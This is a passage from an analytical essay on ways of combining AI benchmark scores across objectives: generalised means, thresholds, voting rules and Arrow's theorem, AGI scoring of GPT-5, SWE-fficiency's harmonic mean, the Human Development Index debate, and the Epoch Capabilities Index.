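| D (70, 60) | 65 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 60 |

A's score drops by 25 points from left to right and D's by only 5, because D's performance is more even. But C still scores higher than D until p falls below about −3.4, so D doesn't rank first under the geometric or harmonic mean, the usual choices for someone who wants balance.

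Lowering p gives more weight to gains on the weaker objective. A small gain on objective i offsets a loss (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(1−p) times as large on objective j. For model A, one point of harmlessness offsets one point of helpfulness at p = 1, 2.25 points at p = 0 and about 5 at p = −1. For C, which is already strong on harmlessness, one point offsets only 0.61 points of helpfulness at p = 0. A developer who trains for the geometric mean (p = 0) therefore has a reason to work on the weakest objective first.

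Ranking by the geometric mean is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms of the scores, so it fits Debreu's theorem with a logarithm as each vᵢ. It is also more practical than the arithmetic mean because a change of units doesn't affect the ranking. For example, doubling every harmlessness score multiplies every model's result by the same factor.

Subtracting a constant does affect it, however, and min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest score. Among A, C and D, this gives A a zero for harmlessness and C a zero for helpfulness, so both have a geometric mean of zero. D therefore wins with 0.41, whereas C wins on the raw scores.

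The minimum, by contrast, can select D, and with suitable weights it can select any model in the Pareto set. Dividing each objective by D's score on it gives D a 1 on both. Another model could then have a minimum above 1 only if it beat D on both objectives, and none does, because D is in the Pareto set.

Scoring a model by its minimum ignores every score except the lowest. A model with 95 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness would tie with D, although it is a Pareto improvement on D. Comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal solves this. Noise is harder to deal with. If a model's true score is 70 on each of ten tests, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, its lowest measured score will average about 65. Adding more tests makes the minimum depend more on unlucky measurement errors.

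### Thresholds, priorities and ideal points

A threshold is a score that a model must reach on one objective before the others count. The buyer who needed a harmlessness of at least 60 can set the threshold at 60 and choose the most helpful model that passes, which is D. A threshold suits all-or-nothing requirements, such as a legal limit.

A threshold works badly for models close to the cut-off. If the buyer raises the requirement from 60 to 61, she gets C, which is 15 points less helpful than D. Suppose harmlessness is the share of 500 test prompts that a model handles safely. If D's true rate is 60%, its measured score has a standard error of 2.2 points, so D would fail the original requirement in about half of repeat tests with new prompts. A developer also gets no credit for raising harmlessness from 20 to 59, or from 60 to 99, and a buyer who sets several strict thresholds may find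 that no model passes.

A lexicographic order ranks models on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. With harmlessness first, the order is C, D, A. A model with a harmlessness of 90.1 and a helpfulness of 5 would rank above all three. Exact ties are rare when scores are finely graded, so the second objective hardly ever affects the ranking.

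One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose harmlessness scores within 5 points of each other count as tied, and three models score 90, 86 and 82 for harmlessness and 50, 60 and 70 for helpfulness. The second model beats the first and the third beats the second, both on helpfulness, but the first beats the third because their harmlessness scores differ by 8 points. Rounding scores into fixed bands avoids the cycle but creates a cut-off at the edge of each band.

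Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order on continuous scores. If such a function f existed, with harmlessness h taking any value from 0 to 100, then at each level of h a model with a helpfulness of 100 would get a higher number than one with 0, leaving a gap between f(h, 0) and f(h, 100). Gaps for different levels can't overlap, because every model at the higher level ranks above every model at the lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of h would have a fraction of its own. But h has uncountably many levels and there are only countably many fractions, so f cannot exist.

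A lexicographic order on continuous scores therefore isn't a commensurating function under the definition. Benchmark scores avoid this problem because they come in steps. For whole-number scores from 0 to 100, 101 × harmlessness + helpfulness gives exactly the lexicographic order. In this weighted sum, a single point of harmlessness outweighs the whole range of helpfulness.

Chebyshev distance measures how far a model falls short of an ideal point z, usually made up of the best score on each objective among the models compared. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts:

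d(M) = max of wᵢ(zᵢ − oᵢ(M)) over all objectives i

The model with the smallest distance wins. For A, C and D the ideal point is (90, 90), and with equal weights the distances are 50, 35 and 30, so D wins. When the ideal score is the same on every objective, as it is here, equal weights make this rule equivalent to the minimum. COPA turns into a Chebyshev rule on ranks when its exponent grows without limit. (COPA's exponent applies to shortfalls, which is why strictness increases with it.)

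Chebyshev distance has the same trouble with ties as the minimum, and decision analysts usually add a small multiple of the total shortfall to break them. Another weakness is that adding a model can move the ideal point and change which model wins. For example, if the new model refuses nearly everything and scores 10 for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, the ideal point moves to (90, 100). D's distance then rises to 40 while C's stays at 35, so C wins.

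### Two ways to score general intelligence

The choice between these rules made a large difference in a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten domains, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory behind most modern IQ tests, and gives each domain 10% of the total score, with 100 meaning AGI.

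They applied the definition to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the two profiles are uneven enough to show how the rules differ. GPT-5 got these scores, converted to percentages of each domain:

| Domain | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 100 |
| Mathematics | 100 |
| General knowledge | 90 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70 |
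| Auditory processing | 60 |
| Working memory | 50 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 |
| Visual processing | 40 |
| Speed | 30 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |

GPT-5's mean is 58, against 27 for GPT-4. On their website, Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 57. The one-point difference comes from working memory, where the individual skill scores add up to 40% of the domain, not 50%.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead. A system that scored 90 overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. That comparison fits poorly with their use of an arithmetic mean, which lets high scores offset low ones.

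In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain because the domains depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. An arithmetic mean can stay high even when one domain has failed completely, while the minimum changes only when the worst domain does. Fourati therefore calculates the generalised mean of the domain scores for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 scores 24 on this measure, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58, and GPT-4 scores 7, compared with 27.

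| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The 16 in the middle of GPT-5's row ought to be 0. One of the ten scores is zero, so their product is zero, and so is its tenth root. To keep the formula from collapsing, Fourati replaces any score below one millionth with one millionth, a floor that can be read as the smallest detectable ability. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 only because of this number. (The definition puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but the published figure comes out only on a scale from 0 to 1. On the larger scale the same floor gives about 10.)

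With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean is 39 and its average over p is about 36, even though its abilities haven't changed. With ten domains and one zero, each tenfold cut in the floor lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth, and no experiment can determine how low the floor should be. Hendrycks and colleagues report domain scores in whole points out of ten, which is too coarse to distinguish no ability from an ability of 1%. Their hypothetical system with 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth would get a geometric mean of 25 with Fourati's floor and 63 with a floor of 1%.

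The floor also exaggerates the first improvement above zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 1%, its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to 39. Fourati simulates an increase to 30%. Much of the resulting large gain in the combined score comes from rising above the floor, though Fourati presents it as evidence that modest improvements in the weakest domain matter most.

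Fourati supports GPT-5's 24 and GPT-4's 7 with results from other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, and both results are closer to 24 than to 58. GPT-4 scored 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions, which is close to its 7. This evidence is weak because the percentages measure different things, there are only two models, and the match for GPT-5 largely disappears with a floor of 1%.

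Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, which compared the model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. None of the scores is zero, so the floor has no effect. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67, and its curve stayed above the others for every p. But it had the highest score on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, so almost any rule would have ranked it first.

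By the published scores, GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, 58.2 to 56.5, but trails it on the geometric mean, 39.7 to 42.3. The reversal depends on a single benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen. Claude scored 36.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5. The geometric mean gives this gap a large influence, which suits a buyer who wants a model to operate software but not one who wants a model to answer questions.

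In a geometric mean, a tiny gap between low scores can count as much as a large gap between high ones. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, Claude scored 1.6 and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0. That 0.6-point difference counts as much as the difference between 80 and 50 on another test.

Fourati's argument depends on whether strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers giving a model a very long input to make up for its lack of long-term memory, or a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. They consider these workarounds inefficient and brittle, especially for work that takes days or weeks. But for a task that fits into one session, a long input may be all a user needs, and a score that treats missing long-term memory as disqualifying would be too harsh. The right p therefore depends on the task, and averaging over p from −1 to 1 still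 requires someone to choose the range.

### Ten tasks out of 498

SWE-fficiency's public leaderboard uses a harmonic mean to rank coding agents, which are AI systems that edit software on their own. Agents get 498 tasks, each of which is to make a real program run faster. An agent's score on a task is its speedup divided by the speedup of an expert's reference solution, so 1 means equally fast. The leaderboard raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001, then takes the harmonic mean.

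Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculated how much each task contributes to a harmonic mean. The mean divides the number of tasks, 498, by the sum of the reciprocals of the agent's speed relative to the expert's. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to that sum. A task on which it is ten times as fast adds 0.1, or 0.9 less, while a task at the floor adds 1,000.

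For the eight agents that Chen and colleagues examined, the worst ten tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 0.225, and one task made up a third of its denominator. If it had matched the expert on that task, its score would have risen to about 0.34.

The harmonic mean makes sense for speeds because it reflects total running time. If every task took one second with the expert's solution, a score of 0.225 would mean that the agent's versions took 4.4 times as long in total, and a program running hundreds of times slower than it could would dominate that total. But SWE-fficiency treats a failed edit as no edit, so the penalty for failing depends on how much the expert sped up that program, and it can differ by a factor of several hundred between two equally complete failures.

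Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalize severe failures, but they object that a reader can't tell whether a high rank reflects good work on most tasks or the absence of a few severe failures. To test this, they raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the denominator. Six of the eight agents changed rank. Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third to first, Claude Opus 4.5 from first to third, and GPT-5 from second to fifth. Chen and colleagues claim only that the order depends on the floor, not that 0.5 is the right one.

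Chen and colleagues also compared the SWE-fficiency leaderboard with that of GSO, a similar benchmark of 102 tasks. GSO uses a threshold, giving an agent credit for a task only if its solution is correct and at least matches the reference. The two leaderboards disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of agents. Applying GSO's threshold to the SWE-fficiency results reduced the disagreements to 6, so the scoring rule explains part of the difference and the tasks explain the rest.

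### The price of a year of life

The United Nations Development Programme faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Anand (2018) explains in *Recasting Human Development Measures* that the index was the arithmetic mean of the three normalised scores until 2010, when the programme switched to the geometric mean. Rodríguez (2010), who was the programme's head of research on the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. Critics had long objected that the old formula valued an improvement the same however much a country already had. Under the geometric mean, a given increase in one of the three scores raises a country's index most when it is in the lowest score.

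In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) objected to the trade-offs this produced. He calculated that keeping a country's index unchanged after the loss of one year of life expectancy would take $0.51 of extra income per person in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar.

Zimbabwe's figure is so low because its income score was almost zero. The 2010 index measured income on a logarithmic scale that started at $163 a year, and life expectancy on a scale that started at 20 years. For income Y and life expectancy L, the value of an extra year under the geometric mean is

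Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

For Zimbabwe, which had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, the geometric mean values an extra year of life at about 50 cents. With the same data and end points, the arithmetic mean would value it at about $18. Even $18 is far below the figure for Qatar, because on a logarithmic scale an extra dollar counts for more in a poor country under either formula. The geometric mean lowers the value by a further factor of about 36, for the same reason that GPT-5's first point of memory storage would count for so much.

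Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be), not welfare, so nobody should read its rates of exchange as the value of a life. On this view, the gap between Zimbabwe and Qatar shows only that extra income adds little to people's capabilities in rich countries. Rodríguez added that the new formula had little effect on the overall results. Africa's average index was 62.3% of the world average, compared with 64.1% under the old formula, and the ranking of countries barely changed because the components are so closely correlated.

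Ravallion found this defence inconsistent. The programme had changed the formula to improve how components substitute for one another, which is a question about their rates of exchange, so it could not then call the resulting rates irrelevant. This seems right to me whatever the index measures, because an index of capabilities also implies how much income offsets a lost year of life. Rodríguez's figures show that the average effect was small, but that doesn't make 51 cents a reasonable rate for a government that uses the index to choose between health care and economic growth.

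*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) proposes an alternative index rather than a return to the arithmetic mean. The index belongs to a family developed by Satya Chakravarty and averages a power of each score, such as its square root. Using square roots ranks countries in the same order as a generalised mean with p = 0.5. This still favours balance, but a score near zero has a less extreme effect, and a year of life in Zimbabwe would be worth about $3.

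*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible rates of exchange than the Human Development Index, but finds that they rank countries less sensibly. It traces each problem to particular axioms behind the two methods and shows how to build an index that avoids both problems.

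## Combining rankings instead of scores

Most of the rules so far depend on the sizes of the scores, and therefore on the scales chosen for them. COPA avoids this by keeping only each model's rank on each objective. Voting theory, also called social choice theory, offers many more rules of this kind. They treat each objective as a voter and combine the objectives' rankings of the models into one.

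Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues argue for voting in *Vote’n’Rank*. People can often tell which of two systems they prefer without being able to say by how much. Even with numerical scores, adding accuracy to computing cost requires inventing a conversion between them, whereas a ranking by accuracy and a ranking by cost can be combined without one. Rofin and colleagues also question compensation between tasks, but under many voting rules a first place on one task can still make up for a last place on another.

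### Majority votes, Borda counts and win rates

Pairwise majority compares models two at a time, and the model that more objectives rank higher wins. The rule is of little use with fewer than three objectives. Models A, B and C are ranked by only two objectives, in opposite orders, so every comparison is a 1–1 tie.

The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on an objective, and adds up the points over all objectives. Mean win rate is the average share of the other models that a model beats. With m models, n objectives and no ties,

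mean win rate = Borda count / (n(m − 1))

so the two always produce the same ranking.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z.

| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on six of the nine tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five. Whichever model someone puts first, another one beats it on most tasks. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. The Borda count still produces a ranking, with X and Y tied at 10 points each and Z behind them at 7.

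Adding a fourth model, W, directly below Y on every task doesn't change the order of X, Y and Z on any task. Y is a Pareto improvement on W, so it gains nine points from beating W on every task, while X gains six. Y now wins by 19 points to 16. (Zhang and Hardt's win rate for X corresponds to 17 points, which doesn't fit their rankings.) The maker of Y could have broken the tie by entering a slightly worse copy of its own model.

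The Borda count does make another kind of manipulation harder. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* proves that choosing which tests to train for is NP-hard under the Borda count and mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. Under the mean, a developer only has to sort the possible gains by size. But NP-hardness is weak protection for a benchmark with few tasks. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 tasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and a computer can check all of the roughly 17 million combinations.

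### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a better voting rule cannot remove all of these problems. With at least three models and at least two objectives, no rule for combining rankings meets all five conditions below. The conditions are adapted to benchmarks, following Zhang and Hardt, and *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026).

| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark | A rule that violates it |
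|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings | Pairwise majority, if people use it only on data without cycles |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking without cycles | Pairwise majority on all data |
| Weak Pareto | If every objective ranks M₁ above M₂, so does the combined ranking | Alphabetical order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of M₁ and M₂ depends only on how each objective orders those two | Borda count and mean win rate |
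| Non-dictatorship | No single objective always decides the order | Ranking by one objective, or a lexicographic order |

The proof uses the same three rankings as the nine-task example. Call a group of objectives decisive if the combined ranking puts one model above another whenever every objective in the group does. By weak Pareto, the group of all objectives is decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members, divide it into two parts, and suppose the objectives rank three models as follows:

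- first part of the group: X, Y, Z
- second part of the group: Z, X, Y
- all objectives outside the group: Y, Z, X

The whole group ranks X above Y, so the combined ranking must too. Z must then come below X or above Y. If Z comes below X, the combined ranking agrees with the first part alone about X and Z, against every other objective. If Z comes above Y, it agrees with the second part alone about Z and Y. By independence, this result holds wherever the third model is ranked. A further step shows that if a part can decide one pair, it can decide every pair and is therefore decisive by itself. Repeating the argument shrinks the group until a single objective remains, which is a dictator.

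Since no voting rule is perfect, Rofin and colleagues offer eight and let users pick one that suits their purpose. Plurality counts only first places. The threshold rule favours the system that comes last least often. Copeland's rule scores each system by the number of systems it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. This always yields a ranking, though often with ties. In their invented example of four systems and five tasks, plurality selects the first system, the Borda count and pairwise majority select the second, and the threshold rule selects the third.

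On GLUE, a set of language tests, the human baseline ranked 15th of 30 by mean score but second under plurality, because people did best on several tasks. Rofin and colleagues also measured how often adding a system changed the order of the existing ones. In each of 50 runs, they started with two GLUE systems and added the others one at a time. The order changed about eight times per run under the Borda count, about three times under Copeland's rule, and never under the mean.

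### A cycle and a reversal in real results

Gordienko and colleagues looked for both problems in the results that HELM, Stanford's framework for evaluating language models, had published for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. On the Formal Logic exam, three of the models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
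| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Every model therefore loses to another on two of the three metrics. The Borda count doesn't separate them either, because each model gets three points.

The cycle depends on ignoring the sizes of the differences. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, although GPT-4's accuracy is 25 percentage points higher. A byte is one character, and a complete answer can be a single letter, so the differences in length probably come from stray spaces or punctuation. Few users would give up any accuracy for such slightly shorter answers, but length counts as much as accuracy in a majority vote.

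The reversal comes from High School World History. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models and ordered them by their average rank on the same three metrics, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Claude-3-Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although none of the three models' results had changed. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude-3-Opus by one place on time and didn't affect GPT-3.5's place. Adding a model can lower another by at most one place per metric, so such reversals happen only between models whose totals are close.

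Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects and reversals in 44. These figures show that the problems are easy to find, not that they are common. A subject counted as cyclic if any three models formed a cycle under any three metrics drawn from six, which allows up to about 30,000 combinations. It counted as having a reversal if any two of the 15 models changed order.

A second experiment gives a better idea of how common cycles are. Gordienko and colleagues applied pairwise majority to 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics on every subject. The result was transitive, meaning it contained no cycles, in 93.65% of the 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

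The 93.65% is less reassuring than it looks because four of the six metrics in this experiment are versions of accuracy that differ only in how much extra text or formatting they tolerate in an answer. Only 4 of the 42 sets of metrics contain just one of these versions. In all the others, versions of accuracy make up at least half of the votes.

Many of the sets of models are also very small. Of the 83 sets, 35 have only three models, and with three models and three metrics even random rankings are transitive 94.4% of the time. For the one set of nine models, the real rankings were transitive 80% of the time with three metrics. This fell to 58% with four, partly because four metrics can tie. The corresponding figures for random rankings were 14% and 0.03%, so the real results clearly have some structure. But a public leaderboard usually has more than nine models, and cycles become more likely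 as models are added.

### When a majority vote gives a ranking

The best-known structure that rules out cycles is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if you can arrange the models along a line so that, for every metric, rank falls as you move away from the top model in either direction. The line could be model size, with speed best at the small end and accuracy best somewhere towards the large end.

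Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the subject Human Aging, with the models listed in their order along the line:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7 | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.2 | 0.380 | 1.013 |

As in Formal Logic, each metric has a different top model, but here the vote produces a consistent ranking. GPT-4-0613 beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106-Preview on time and length.

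Rankings of three models are single-peaked exactly when one model, the middle one on the line, never comes last. The Formal Logic rankings are not single-peaked, because each model comes last once: GPT-3.5 on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked rankings never produce a majority cycle if the number of voters, here the metrics, is odd. If each metric's top model is marked on the line, the model at the middle mark wins. It beats any model to its left on every metric whose mark is at the same point or further right, and those metrics form a majority. The same argument works for models to its right.

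Whether the condition holds depends heavily on the metrics. With three metrics at a time, Gordienko and colleagues found these shares:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Transitive majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

Replacing two of the three accuracy metrics with efficiency metrics (time and length) reduces the share of single-peaked cases from 99.98% to 39.79%. The share of transitive votes falls much less because single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking.

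The 99.94% in the second row needs some caution because two nearly identical accuracy metrics will usually agree and outvote the efficiency metric. The vote avoids cycles there because it is close to a dictatorship, with accuracy alone nearly determining the ranking. In the third row, where no single quality is counted more than twice and time and length often conflict with accuracy, about one vote in five fails to give a ranking.

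For benchmarks with several metrics, Gordienko and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Turn each metric's scores into a ranking, and check whether the rankings are single-peaked or meet one of two similar conditions. If they do, report the majority ranking.
2. If they don't, check the majority vote directly, since it may be transitive anyway.
3. If it isn't, look for a model that beats every other model.
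4. If there is none, report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, together with the conflicting results inside the group. Users can then choose from this shortlist by their own priorities, such as accuracy.

The test used 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, and compared seven classifiers on accuracy and two running times. Only four datasets met one of the conditions in the first step, but 40 had a transitive majority vote. Another 21 had a classifier that beat all the others, and for 18 of the remaining 19, the method produced a shortlist of fewer than seven classifiers.

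The procedure reports cycles instead of forcing a ranking, but its shortlist may not narrow the choice. On Formal Logic, the shortlist contains all three models. Choosing among them by accuracy gives GPT-4, which a user who put accuracy first could have picked without a vote.

Gordienko and colleagues also advise testing how much the result depends on the particular questions. When they resampled the MMLU questions and reran the vote on accuracy, time and length, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

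The MMLU results come from models of 2023 and early 2024, which newer models have surpassed. Any models with the same rankings would produce the same cycle and reversal, but the frequencies could be quite different today. Models that write out long reasoning before answering probably vary much more in time and length than these did.

### More disagreement, less stability

Zhang and Hardt had found a related pattern two years earlier. The more the rankings of models differ between a benchmark's tasks, the easier it is to change the combined ranking. They call this difference "diversity" and measure it as 1 minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard statistic for the agreement between several rankings. Diversity is 0 when every task ranks the models in the same order and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated.

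Their second measure, sensitivity, is the largest change in the ranking that they could produce without changing the order of the models on any task. For benchmarks that use mean win rate, they ranked the top 20% of models among themselves, then searched for the combination of weaker models that changed this ranking most when added. They recorded the share of pairs that swapped places, and the largest move by any model as a fraction of the largest possible move.

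They tested 11 such benchmarks: three from HELM, seven from HEIM (which evaluates image generators), and BigCode (which tests programming). On more than half of them, at least one model moved at least half of the possible distance. HEIM had 26 models, so the top 20% is five models and half the distance is only two places, though that could still take a model from first place to third.

Adding models has no effect on a mean of raw scores, so for the seven benchmarks that average scores Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's expected score s becomes

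αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score against random answers. Since p is the same for every model, the order on the task doesn't change, but the gaps between models shrink by the factor α. This has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the task's weight by α. Zhang and Hardt let α fall to 1% or lower, so they were in effect allowing one task to count 100 times as much as another. It is a stretch to call that an irrelevant change, as they do, but the result does show how far a ranking depends on equal weights.

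| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Keeping at least half of the answers in every task intact limits the change in the tasks' relative weights to a factor of two. Even within that limit, 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard swapped order, and one model moved 45% of the possible distance in the ranking.

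For benchmarks that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of swapped pairs and 0.77 with the largest move. For those that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt's plots also include two artificial benchmarks, one that repeats a single task 100 times and one with random scores. These lie at the two extremes and may make the relationship look stronger than it is among real benchmarks. A positive correlation is still expected, because the choice of rule affects the overall ranking mostly when the tasks give different rankings.

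### What averages assume instead

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use only rankings. A mean of raw scores on fixed scales always gives a ranking, places a Pareto improvement above the model it improves on, and keeps two models in the same order when a third is added. It can do this because it uses the sizes of the differences, which Arrow's independence condition excludes. Two models can swap places under the mean when the gap between them on a task changes, even if their order on each task stays the same.

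The mean requires scores that are comparable across objectives. Otherwise, as Zhang and Hardt point out, a task with a wide spread of scores can almost determine the overall ranking by itself. Even if the spreads are similar, gains may be easier to achieve on one task than on another, which gives developers an incentive to work on the easier one.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds for numerical scores if the combined ranking must stay the same whenever someone changes the unit and zero point of a single objective's scale. To avoid this result, an evaluator must treat some feature of the scales as meaningful. For the geometric mean, that feature is the zero point. Normalising over the models being compared makes the ranking depend again on which other models are included, as in the min-max example with model E.

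HELM's earlier general leaderboards, HELM Classic and HELM Lite, ranked models by mean win rate. Xu and colleagues switched to the mean score for HELM Capabilities in 2025 because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, and because tiny differences in score can reverse ranks.

The second problem is worst when many models have similar scores. Suppose 10 of the 21 other models on a five-test leaderboard score less than one percentage point above a given model on one test. If the model gains one point on that test, perhaps through luck, it overtakes all 10. Its mean win rate rises by 10/21 × 1/5, or 9.5 percentage points, while its mean score rises by only 0.2 points.

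Averaging the scores avoids both problems but relies on the five tests having comparable scales. HELM Capabilities counts a gain of 0.01 on GPQA the same as a gain of 0.01 on WildBench. The GPQA gain means one more correct answer per hundred questions, while the WildBench gain means a 0.09-point rise in the average grade that AI models give replies on a scale from 1 to 10.

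## Combined scores whose weights nobody states

HELM Capabilities weights its five tests equally, so anyone who disagrees can choose other weights and recalculate the ranking. Statistical indexes and preference ratings don't state their weights. In a statistical index, an estimation procedure determines how much each benchmark counts. Preference ratings come from people or AI models that pick the better of two answers, each applying their own unstated weights to accuracy, tone or safety.

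### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that have taken different benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that every model m has a single capability C_m, and that every benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The model's score on the benchmark should then be

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

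The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The slope, also called discrimination, determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If the slope is 2, a model only one unit above the difficulty scores 88%.

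Psychologists use similar formulas, called item response theory, to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. They apply the formulas to individual questions, whereas Epoch uses the average score on a whole benchmark because results for single questions often aren't available.

Nobody can observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores is as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

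The scores don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The original fit therefore sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The index has no maximum, and a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

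### What acts as a weight

The formula contains no weights, but the fitting procedure creates them. Suppose the difficulties and slopes are already known, and ignore the small penalty. A model's estimated capability is then the value at which

Σ w_b × (actual score on b − predicted score on b) = 0, where w_b = α_b p_b(1 − p_b)

Here p_b is the predicted score, and w_b is the steepness of the benchmark's curve at the model's capability. A benchmark has the most influence when its slope is high and the model scores about 50% on it. At a score of 95%, its weight falls to 19% of what it would be at 50%, and at 99% it falls to 4%.

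The same benchmark therefore has different weights for different models. For example, an older coding test might have a difficulty of −1 and a new mathematics test a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. For a model with a capability of 2, an extra point in mathematics raises the estimate about 5.5 times as much as an extra point in coding. For a model with a capability of −1, the coding point raises it about 5.5 times as much as the mathematics point, and neither ratio depends on how important anyone considers coding or mathematics.

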